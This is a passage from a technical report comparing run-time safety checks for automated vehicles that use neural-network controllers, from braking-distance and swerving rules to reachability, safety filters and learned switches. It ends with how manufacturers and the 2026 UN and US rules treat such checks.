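The example doesn't establish as much as they suggest, because a conventional checker could use their density test without a snow filter. It could discard every point closer than the stopping distance, whether or not the point came from snow, and then test whether the remaining points are dense enough. Scattered snowflakes would leave only small holes, while a motorcycle would leave a large one. This checker should accept the road whenever a certificate could pass. It would have to process the whole scan and put the points in order,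 but both steps are much easier to verify than a neural network.

The argument for certificates is stronger for cameras, because no comparably simple rule finds lane lines in an image, while checking proposed lines takes only a few standard operations. Certificates are therefore most useful where finding the evidence is difficult.

Jackson and colleagues also see a problem with controllers that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, because such a network may not be able to justify its actions. This seems less serious for the lidar certificate, because whatever selects the readings doesn't have to be trusted. A separate program could select them for a network that wasn't designed to produce certificates.

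### A second, simpler view of the road

*Perception Simplex* takes the approach that Jackson and colleagues rejected. It applies the Simplex idea of a simple, trusted backup to perception by using a conventional lidar program to detect obstacles independently of the neural network. If the program detects an obstacle that the network has missed and the car might hit, the system brakes.

The program has a much easier task than the network because, to avoid a collision, the car needs to know only where an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, not what it is. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake too early, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the design needs a strict limit on overestimates. Bansal and colleagues allowed 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance in their tests. At 52 m this is 2.7 m, more than the 2 m the coasting car has to spare, so the braking-distance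 check would have to allow for this error.

The program compares lidar points one above another. The line between two neighbouring points is level on a flat road and steep on the back of a car, and the program treats a change of more than 10° in the line's angle as the start of an obstacle. Because the rule is simple geometry, the team could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. Nobody has a comparable result for a large neural network.

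This detection distance then determines a safe speed. If D is the distance available for stopping and ρ is the response time, the car can stop for a stationary obstacle from any speed up to

√((bρ)² + 2bD) − bρ

The team's simulated car braked at 7.5 m/s² and responded in 0.01 s, which gave a limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). This implies a D of only about 21 m, although the lidar had a range of 100 m. Its beams were so far apart that the program could guarantee detecting the back of a car, 0.75 m high, only at short range. With the same D but the running example's braking of 5 m/s² and response time of 0.5 s, the limit would be 12.2 m/s (44 km/h). The lidar on Waymo's test cars has more closely spaced beams, which let the program detect any obstacle at least 0.5 m high within 75 m. That is just enough distance for the car in the running example to stop from 25 m/s.

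The guarantee holds only if the air is clear and the obstacle both reflects the lidar's beams and is wide enough for one to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 m. Very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces might not reflect the beams. As a rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

The team tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car might have hit. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as correctly detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in 10 the program had split one vehicle into two. This is good evidence that the program detects ordinary road users in good weather. The test did not cover snow, the condition on which Jackson and colleagues based their objection.

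### Borrowing lane information from the network

Detecting every obstacle can make a car stop for harmless ones. *Perception Simplex* has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the trusted program use the network's lane lines. The car still brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane.

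Safety engineers normally forbid a trusted program from using untrusted information. The team allows it if the information is independent of the function the program protects, here obstacle detection. They represent the driving software as a diagram with arrows from each function to the functions that use its output. Lane detection counts as independent if no path of arrows connects it with obstacle detection in either direction. They prove that if only the obstacle detector fails, the car is still as safe as before.

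If both functions fail, the car is less safe than with *Perception Simplex*. The network might miss a stopped car and also misplace the lane line, so the trusted program finds the stopped car but assigns it to the next lane. The team accepts this risk because a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger of drifting into other traffic.

Their definition of independence also doesn't account for common causes. Two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both depend on the same earlier step. In the experiments, one network produced both the lane lines and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. A fault in a shared part of such a network could affect both outputs at once, so the double failure that the proof excludes may not be rare.

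The team tested the design in CARLA, with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| Design | Crashes, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
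|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| *Perception Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The *Perception Simplex* result supports part of Jackson and colleagues' case. Its simple perception was verifiable and, in these tests, sensitive, but it wasn't tolerant, because it stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. Lane information largely solved this, but it meant relying on lane lines from a neural network. The experiments assumed those lines were correct, so they didn't test the main new risk.

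The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. When one car follows another, this means treating the car ahead as parked, as the lidar certificate does. The guarantee also depends on the lidar working.

*Synergistic Simplex* has a second connection, from the trusted program back to the network's planner. The program can use it to report the missed obstacle and request a new plan instead of braking at once. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes otherwise. In a separate simulator, nuPlan, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner could change lanes early enough. The team couldn't try this in CARLA because the driving network there couldn't accept such requests, so the two connections have not yet run together in one car.

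## Can the check be less cautious without losing its guarantee?

The braking-distance check assumes at every moment that the car ahead is about to brake as hard as it can. In the running example, a coasting car therefore needs a gap of 50 m. If the car ahead were certain to hold its speed of 20 m/s, 5 m would be enough, with 2.5 m for the half-second cycle and 2.5 m for slowing from 25 to 20 m/s. The other 45 m is there in case the car ahead makes an emergency stop.

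Ruan and colleagues note that RSS distances are also cautious about the follower's own acceleration and braking. If the brakes in the running example deliver 8 m/s² instead of the guaranteed 5, coasting needs only 26.6 m.

This caution slows the vehicle and causes interventions when nothing is wrong. A vehicle controlled by an ordinary network covered only 80 m in 100 seconds under the strictest rule that Bombarda and colleagues tested.

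A better formula can't shorten the required gap much. For two cars in one lane, the three-case condition already accepts nearly every action that its assumptions allow. A designer who wants shorter gaps has to give the car a better fallback or make stronger assumptions about other drivers or the controller.

### The car behind

Braking can also endanger the traffic behind. Suppose a driver is 20 m behind the controlled car, with both travelling at 25 m/s, and takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 5 m/s². If the checker brakes at 5 m/s² for a single half-second cycle, the gap shrinks by about 3 m before the driver reacts. If it keeps braking to come to a standstill, the driver hits the car at a relative speed of 7.5 m/s.

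The minimum safe following distance depends on how hard the car in front brakes. With the same reaction time, a driver needs 37.5 m behind a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and 60.9 m behind one that brakes at 8 m/s². *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that RSS limits how hard cars may brake so that a follower at the minimum distance has room to respond.

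Planning to brake gently protects the car behind but requires a longer gap in front. If the fallback in the running example braked at 2 m/s², the coasting car would need 143.75 m instead of 50 m. A better compromise is to keep hard braking as the fallback and intervene early with the gentlest action that passes the check.

In the mirrored condition that Prebet and colleagues prove for a faster car behind, the fallback is to accelerate. Let w be the speed of the car behind, V the top speed, A the greatest acceleration and A₀ the acceleration that the controlled car can always achieve. For a proposed acceleration a of at most A₀ that doesn't take the car to its top speed within the cycle, the gap behind must exceed

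(V − v)²/(2A₀) − (V − w)²/(2A) + (1 − a/A₀)((V − v)T − ½aT²)

The last term is the extra room needed because the car may not start accelerating until the next decision. In the earlier example, V is 30 m/s, v is 20 m/s, w is 25 m/s and both accelerations are 2 m/s². The 18.75 m gap given there applies only if the car accelerates at 2 m/s². With T = 0.5 s, the car needs 23.75 m behind it to coast and 38.4 m to brake at 5 m/s².

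With a third car ahead, also travelling at 20 m/s, the controlled car has 26 m of space in front of it and 22 m behind it. The check on the car ahead accepts coasting, which needs 25 m, but rejects accelerating at 2 m/s², which needs 29.35 m. The check on the car behind accepts that acceleration but rejects coasting. No acceleration in between passes both checks.

Combining the two proofs doesn't protect the car on both sides, because each relies on its own fallback and the car can't brake and accelerate at once. Larger gaps don't help either, because the controlled car must stop if the car ahead stops for good, and the model lets the car behind keep driving at top speed. A proof for cars on both sides therefore has to assume that the driver behind reacts, as RSS and the convoy proof by Loos and colleagues do.

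The guarantee also depends on an assumption about traffic further ahead. When Prebet and colleagues verified networks that received data on up to four other cars, they assumed that each of the more distant cars was faster than the one behind it, so that the car directly ahead would not run into the next one.

### Swerving as a second fallback

A car can also avoid an obstacle by steering around it. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki) extends RSS to cover this when the next lane or the shoulder is free.

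Swerving is attractive at high speed because it takes almost the same time at any speed, so the distance covered grows roughly in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square. With their car dimensions, a car at 25 m/s must move about 2.3 m sideways to clear the one in front, which takes about 1.5 seconds at a comfortable sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². The table uses their values to estimate the distance needed to avoid a stationary car, excluding the response time.

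| Speed | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 10 m | 17 m |
| 15 m/s | 56 m | 22.5 m | 24 m |
| 25 m/s | 156 m | 62.5 m | 38 m |
| 30 m/s | 225 m | 90 m | 45 m |

De Iaco and colleagues compared swerving with braking at a comfortable 2 m/s², a rate chosen partly out of concern for tailgaters. Swerving needed less distance at speeds above 8 m/s, and at 20 m/s it cut the required following distance by 65 to 79%. The advantage is smaller if the car can rely on braking at 5 m/s², and it begins only above about 16 m/s.

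The shortest possible swerve has no simple formula, so the method uses a slightly longer swerve that does. The car steers one way at a fixed angle, then the other way at the same angle, without braking. Evaluating the formula takes almost no computing time. The proof treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels never slide. When this model and a more detailed one that includes tyre forces both kept to the comfort limits, their distances differed by at most 7.7% at speeds up to 15 m/s. At all speeds from 8 to 30 m/s, a car free to steer and brake as hard as its tyres allowed needed less distance than the formula gave.

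With the 0.1-second response time used in De Iaco and colleagues' tests, the car in the running example would need about 19 m to swerve behind the braking car, compared with 41 m to brake. The short response time matters a great deal because RSS also requires sideways room, in case both cars drift towards each other while they respond. With De Iaco and colleagues' values, this is 0.22 m for a response time of 0.1 seconds but 3.1 m for 0.5 seconds. At 0.5 seconds, the car would have to move more than 5 m sideways, although their lanes are only 3.7 m wide.

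The proof also assumes that a braking car doesn't swerve, but a driver making an emergency stop may well steer toward the same empty lane. A car following at 19 m cannot fall back on braking, since braking at once would need 37.5 m. If another vehicle moves alongside, the car has no safe action left. A checker could accept the 19 m gap only while it could guarantee that the next lane would stay free until the swerve was complete.

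### Planning an escape for each situation

A car can compute a new escape route in every planning cycle instead of relying on one fixed fallback. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff describe a system that does this for any motion planner.

1. The planner proposes an intended path, usually several seconds long, based on what other road users will most likely do.
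2. A *set-based prediction* calculates every place that each road user could legally occupy at each future moment.
3. The system finds the last moment on the intended path at which the car could still escape, called the *time-to-react*.
4. From that point it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, which avoids all the predicted areas and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

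The car may follow the intended path only if the system has completed these steps. Otherwise, the car continues with the plan the system verified in the previous cycle, including the stored escape. As in the braking check, each accepted plan leaves the car a safe option for the next cycle.

The coasting car in the running example has a time-to-react of 0.58 seconds, which is how long it can wait before braking at b. For one car following another, the method therefore gives about the same answer as the braking check. It can be less cautious on multi-lane roads, because an escape route may include steering and because traffic rules exclude some movements of other vehicles.

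The predicted areas grow quickly. If the car ahead travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², it will be 16 to 21 m further on after one second and 25 to 69 m further on after three. Pek and Althoff acknowledge that this growth can make a system reject many reasonable plans. They limit the problem by requiring the intended path to be safe only up to the time-to-react.

Braking more gently for comfort makes the problem worse. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler escape takes longer, so the prediction must cover more time and the predicted areas grow. Stopping from 25 m/s takes 3.1 seconds at 8 m/s² but 12.5 seconds at 2 m/s². The paper's tests used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

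The calculation must also finish in time. Pek and Althoff considered earlier methods too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more. They simplified the vehicle model and planned forward and sideways motion separately, which gives an optimisation problem a computer can solve quickly. This may miss an escape that needs closely coordinated braking and steering, in which case the car falls back on its stored plan. In a separate paper, Pek and Althoff showed how to approximate the states that are safe indefinitely, with computing time that grows only in proportion to the number of road users. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff handle busy scenes by computing a rough, cautious answer first and refining it while time remains.

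Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define *legal safety* as never causing an accident while others behave in any way that traffic rules permit. A tailgater who runs into the car has broken those rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover that crash. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee also depends on rules that drivers may break. Their prediction can adjust to individual road users who break the rules, so the guarantee can cover some violations, but not all.

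Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car carried out only safe paths, even when its planner had no information about other road users. This is good evidence that the method can restrain a poor planner. Pek and Althoff also drove a BMW 7-series with random steering and acceleration commands as the intended motion. They concluded from recorded traffic that the method needn't be overly cautious, although the people in a recording can't react to what the car does.

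The approach also works with newer controllers. *SanDRA* uses likely paths to rule out decisions that would break traffic rules, and set-based predictions to rule out unsafe ones. It computes fail-safe plans in parallel.

### Changing the action as little as possible

A *predictive safety filter* combines the search for an escape with the correction of the proposed action. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed the best-known version. In each cycle, the filter looks for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ that solves the following problem:

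minimise (a₀ − proposed action)²

subject to three conditions: the motion follows the vehicle model, every predicted state is safe, and the last state belongs to a set in which a known controller can keep the car safe for ever. If the proposal can begin such a sequence, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the car carries out the closest action that can. The rest of the sequence is a stored escape plan, which the car can use if the next calculation fails.

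If braking is the only escape, the filter gives the same result as action projection, an upper limit on acceleration of about 0.75 m/s² at 52 m in the running example. The filter becomes more useful when the plan can combine braking and steering, a case that no simple formula covers. However, the computer must then solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and the plan must work for everything the surrounding traffic might do, not only the most likely movements.

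*Control barrier functions* avoid planning a whole sequence. They measure how far the car is from the edge of safety and limit how quickly it may approach that edge. For car following, a natural measure is the spare distance

m = d − v²/(2b) + u²/(2B)

which is 14.5 m in the running example. If the car ahead brakes at B, m shrinks at a rate of v(1 + a/b). The barrier condition allows this rate to be at most km, where k is a constant that the designer chooses. The permitted acceleration is therefore

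a ≤ b(km/v − 1)

With k = 1 per second, the car must brake at 2.1 m/s² or more. With k = 2, it may accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s², almost the same limit as in the braking check. A small k makes the car slow down earlier and more gradually, which is more cautious but also more comfortable.

The difference between 0.8 and 0.75 m/s² matters because the barrier condition's safety guarantee assumes that the controller adjusts the acceleration continuously. If the car holds 0.8 m/s² for a full half-second cycle, it uses 14.6 m of spare distance but has only 14.5 m. A real system therefore needs an extra margin for the time between decisions.

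Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list other difficulties. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated vehicle with limited braking and steering is an open problem. The correction is quick to compute if the vehicle's response to its controls has the right mathematical form, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee an answer in time. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can also switch the limit on and off repeatedly, causing the same kind of chatter as a simple replacement rule.

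### Computing the largest possible envelope

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the largest set of states from which a car can stay safe. It treats driving as a game in which the car chooses its best action and everything outside its control does its worst. Each state receives a value, the smallest gap that the car can guarantee from then on:

value(now) = the smaller of the current gap and the best value(next) the car can guarantee

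A state is safe if its value is positive. The computer starts with the gap in each state and applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. The method is named after the differential equation that forms its continuous version.

For two cars in one lane, with instant reactions and b no greater than B, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives the familiar condition that d must exceed v²/(2b) − u²/(2B), so it can't shorten the following distance in the running example. It is useful for motions that have no such formula, like skidding through a bend. *Reachability in Vehicle Lateral Stability* (Jemioł, 2025) applies it to electronic stability control, which stops a car from spinning.

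The main drawback is the amount of computing. With 100 steps for each quantity, a table of the gap and two speeds has a million entries. Adding the car's sideways position and heading brings it to ten billion. Engineers usually do this work in advance and store the results.

Jemioł describes a flight-safety system that stores envelopes for selected conditions and interpolates between them. Interpolation was more than 40,000 times faster than direct calculation for problems with two quantities, and more than a million times faster for larger problems. But nobody has proved that the interpolated envelopes are safe, so the system gives up part of its guarantee to gain speed.

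Another solution, FaSTrack, lets the planner use a simple vehicle model. Engineers calculate in advance how far a more realistic vehicle could stray from the simple model's path, then enlarge every obstacle by that distance. Because this distance covers the worst case, the planner may not find a path through narrow spaces. A later method, PARC, allows for errors that vary along the path and assumes that the planner cooperates with the controller that follows its path. PARC is therefore less cautious near obstacles, and has produced provably safe paths for a car that drifts sideways into a parking space.

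### Learning when to switch

The checker can also learn when to hand control to the fallback. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make this decision in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, rewarding it for each moment that the untrusted controller remained in charge.

The usual safe rule lets the untrusted controller act only if the fallback could recover from the next state. This forbids the untrusted controller from briefly entering a state from which the fallback would crash, even if the untrusted controller always gets itself out safely. A switch that permits this can use the untrusted controller more.

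To make the learner avoid crashes, Miller and colleagues add a penalty of

−r/(γⁿ(1 − γ))

where r is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of possible states and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The penalty is large enough to outweigh all the rewards the learner could ever collect. They proved that if a safe way of switching exists, the policy with the highest total reward is safe.

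In practice, they replaced n with the length of a training run. For the car-following task, with runs of 150 steps, γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the penalty is about −424. They then compared the learned switch with one that uses reachability to predict motion under the untrusted controller, testing each in 100 randomly varied situations per task. The table shows how much of the time the untrusted controller was in control.

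| Task | Learned switch | Reachability switch | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 65.3% | 19.5% | 0 with either |
| Following a turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% | 0 with either |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% | 0 with either |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% | 0 with either |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% | 0 with either |

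The learned switch was far less restrictive in three tasks and more restrictive in two. It took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachability switch took from 5 milliseconds for car following to 876 milliseconds for the group of four.

In a smaller set of tests, the team changed the starting positions and speeds. The learned switch stayed safe in all of them, but the reachability switch violated the safety distance in one of the three car-following cases. The violation is surprising because, for that task, the reachability switch used the set of states from which the fallback can recover, which makes it provably safe if the run starts inside the set. The run most likely started outside it. In the other tasks, the reachability switch checked only for a predicted violation and had no such guarantee.

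The safety proof does not cover the learned switch's network as it actually runs, because the theorem applies to the best possible policy and training only approximates that policy. The team selected its networks by testing them. In two tasks, the learned policy was clearly not the best possible one, since reachability allowed more use of the untrusted controller. Zero violations in 100 runs is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

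The method also no longer treats the controller as a black box. Part of its advantage comes from relying on the untrusted controller to recover from dangerous situations by itself, so any guarantee would apply only to the controller used in training. An update to the driving software could make the same switch dangerous. The car-following task was also easier than the running example, because the car ahead held a constant speed and never made an emergency stop.

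### Choosing among several fallbacks

A designer can allow more actions without trusting the controller by verifying several fallbacks. The checker then accepts an action if at least one fallback could recover afterwards. Jäger and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path.

They calculated in advance the states from which each fallback could bring the robot back safely. Because this depends on how sharply the path bends, they divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and calculated a separate set of states for each. While driving, the robot considers only the bends just ahead and uses the states that are safe for all of them, so it doesn't have to prepare for a sharp left turn on a path that curves gently to the right.

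The team chose two fallbacks from 24 versions of a path-following controller. The slow one travelled at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the fast one travelled at 1.5 m/s. Preparation took about 100 minutes per version. In 1,000 simulated runs of each design, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds, and the robot always stayed within the 1 m limit. Having both fallbacks let the main controller stray slightly farther before the checker intervened, an average of 0.44 m compared with 0.41 m for the slow fallback alone and 0.39 m for the fast one alone.

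These simulations used the same equations of motion as the calculations. On the physical robot, predicting one control period (50 milliseconds) ahead was not enough, and the robot strayed by as much as 11 m. With predictions 0.5 seconds ahead, each fallback kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but the design that combined them exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions, when the robot went directly to the faster fallback. With predictions 0.75 seconds ahead, none of the designs exceeded the limit.

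Adding a fallback made the real system less safe at a setting where each fallback had worked alone. The combination is safe in the proof's model, but the robot didn't match that model closely enough. The team restored safety by making the checker look further ahead, which also made it more cautious again. They found the right distance by experiment rather than proof.

Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most over 81,749 control cycles. The team then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Excluding the start and finish, the checker intervened about once per run over three runs, for roughly a second each time, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path.

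A car's natural fallbacks are braking and swerving. The checker could use braking by default and add swerving only when the next lane is certain to stay free. This seems the most promising way to shorten gaps without relying on the untrusted controller. However, the robot's results suggest that the switch between the two should be tested on a real car as thoroughly as each manoeuvre.

### How the methods compare

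| Method | Guarantee | Model needed | Computing while driving | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking-distance check | No collision with the car ahead, for any length of trip | Limits on braking, speed and delay | One short formula | Large gaps, but close to the minimum if braking is the only escape |
| Braking or swerving (De Iaco and colleagues) | No collision between two cars if the next lane is free | Steering limits, car dimensions and sideways room | A few formulas | Shorter gaps at high speed |
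| Set-based prediction with a stored escape (Pek and Althoff) | The car never causes an accident while others obey the rules | Road layout, traffic rules and limits on all road users | Prediction and optimisation in every cycle | Depends on the scene; grows with the time needed to escape |
| Predictive safety filter | A safe plan is always available | Vehicle model and a set of safe final states | Optimisation in every cycle | Smallest change to the action; depends on the final set |
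| Control barrier function | The car stays in the safe set if control is continuous | A valid barrier function | One formula or a small optimisation | Adjustable; can chatter near the edge |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Safety from every state in the computed set | Full model and limits on disturbances | Little if stored; very heavy otherwise | Least possible for the model, apart from numerical error |
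| Learned switch (Miller and colleagues) | Proved for the ideal policy, only tested for the trained network | A simulator that includes the untrusted controller | 3 to 6 ms in the tests | Lower in three of five tasks |
| Several fallbacks (Jäger and colleagues) | Recovery by at least one fallback, if the model is accurate | A verified recovery region for each fallback | 0.028 ms on average | Slightly lower than with one fallback |

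## How do manufacturers and regulators use run-time checks?

Mobileye and Waymo both describe run-time safety rules for automated cars, but neither description includes a proof about the code in those cars. New international rules require manufacturers to argue, with evidence, that an automated car is safe. A run-time check can be part of that argument, but the manufacturer decides whether to use one.

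### What companies describe

In Mobileye's description of RSS, an automated car brakes as soon as the gap falls below the RSS distance and keeps braking until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. This rule is coarser than a check on each proposed action, because at 52 m the car in the running example would have to brake even though coasting is safe.

The other four RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and evasive action. The last requires the car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another, even if it has to cross a lane line. A checker whose only fallback is braking can't carry out that rule.

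Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of on-board software that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo added it because people can't easily trace the decisions of a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

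This sounds like the checker described in earlier sections, but Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. If a learned model judges whether a path risks a collision, someone has to show that this model is reliable too, so the checker has the same verification problem as the controller it checks. Waymo may use ordinary formulas for the physical limits and learned models only for harder judgements. In its description, it doesn't say whether it does this or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

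NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) uses the name Halos for a broad collection of hardware, software, tools and models that covers training, simulation and the computer in the car. A manufacturer could run a braking-distance check on that computer, but the Halos name alone doesn't mean that a car has such a check.

Outsiders can learn different things from a formula, a described architecture and a proof about code.

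| What is public | What outsiders can check | What they still can't tell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula | The algebra and the assumptions | Whether a car applies it, and with which values | RSS |
| A description of an architecture | Whether the design makes sense | How the check decides and how often it is wrong | Waymo's validation layer |
| A proof about running code | Whether the program applies the proved check | Whether the vehicle and its sensors match the model | VeriPhy's small robot |

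A company's check may work well even without a proof. Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver and that they make roads safer in the cities it serves. That record is evidence about the whole car on those roads, but it doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the validation layer, since a good driving network might seldom need that layer.

### Agreeing on what other drivers might do

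Two manufacturers can use the same formula and still keep very different gaps, because they may make different assumptions about how hard the car ahead could brake. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that designers must consider in an automated car's safety models.

The assumptions depend on the situation. When one car follows another, the designer has to choose a value for B. When a parked van hides part of the road, the designer has to assume a maximum speed for anyone who might come out from behind it.

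The standard doesn't give numerical values for these limits. A designer who follows it must include B in the model but can choose its value. In the running example, raising B from 6 to 8 m/s² increases the gap needed for coasting from 41.7 m to 50 m. The standard therefore makes safety models easier to compare but doesn't ensure that they are equally cautious.

Mobileye reports that the China ITS Industry Alliance approved a standard in 2019 that uses RSS to define a minimum safe distance, a dangerous situation and the proper response to it.

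### The UN rules of June 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The forum wrote two instruments because countries belong to different treaties.

- **UN Regulation No. 185** belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.
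- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, explains that each country is expected to start the process of taking some or all of such a regulation into its own law. A country that finds it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* was therefore too short.

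Both instruments rely on a *safety case*. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after sale and have a safety management system, which is an organised process for finding and reducing risks throughout the product's life. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a co-chair of the working group said the rules depend more on these three elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

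The main safety requirement is that the system drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) adds that the system must handle normal, critical and failure situations within its operational design domain. It also says that manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road data because no single method is enough.

None of the provisions that Gardner summarises requires a separate run-time checker or sets a following distance. A manufacturer could satisfy them with a checker, a driving network that it has verified directly, or another design that it can defend. An amendment to the global regulation was proposed two weeks before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs summarises it as asking manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, for example through a fallback, redundancy or diverse systems. A Simplex design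 with a verified braking controller would be a natural choice, but a fallback is only one of the responses that the amendment lists.

The older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific because it sets fixed values for reaction time and braking. Its original scope was also much narrower. The text hosted by MarkLines limits the system to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Regulators can more easily agree on numbers for one manoeuvre on one kind of road than for every vehicle from a city taxi to a motorway lorry.

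### Can a regulation forbid collisions?

The draft global regulation states that "the driving behaviour of the [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, supported the regulation overall but objected to this sentence. It argued that no system can meet an absolute ban, because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably, and cars need time to react and room to stop. It preferred a ban on unreasonable risk.

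The group also objected to the comparison with a competent and careful driver. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can test and certify their own cars. The draft doesn't specify how well such a driver drives or how a manufacturer should show that its system drives as well.

The objection to the word "collisions" seems weaker than the objection to the comparison, because the sentence forbids only *causing* a collision. If a car kept its safe distance until another driver cut in 30 m ahead, it arguably did not cause the crash that followed. Someone still has to define what the car should have done, and a braking-distance formula could help. With agreed values for b, B and T, an investigator could calculate from recorded data whether the car had kept the required gap before the other driver cut in.

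The UN's guidance is looser. A proposal for it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers explain how they interpret the "competent and careful driver" benchmark. They could compare the system with data on human drivers or define the behaviour they expect of it, and the authorities would not presume either approach to be better. This flexibility makes sense while researchers still disagree about the benchmark, but it means that two approved cars might keep quite different gaps in the same traffic.

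Regulators are also considering special rules for networks that handle the whole driving task. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of these end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its concerns include limited insight into their decisions, results that engineers can't reproduce, and crashes that investigators can't explain. A checker would help investigators explain crashes if it recorded each proposed action, its own decision and the brake response. They could tell whether the network proposed something unsafe, the checker wrongly accepted it, or the brakes delivered too little force, though they still might not learn why the network proposed the action.

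### Brake rules in the United States

US brake rules are written for vehicles in which a driver presses a pedal. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing them for vehicles without manual controls. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that such a vehicle would no longer need a brake pedal, but its on-board systems would have to apply the brakes without signals from outside the vehicle. In tests, technicians would use a brake input specified by the manufacturer instead of a given force on the pedal. The required stopping distances would stay the same.

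The tests would show that a car can stop, but NHTSA acknowledged that the proposal doesn't address "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". The tests would therefore provide evidence for b in the braking-distance check, but not for the checker itself.

Another part of the proposal would make the brake warning light visible from every seat, so that passengers can decide whether to use the vehicle. The checker needs this information more urgently than passengers do, because a fault that turns on the light may mean that the car can no longer achieve b, and every later check would then use the wrong value.

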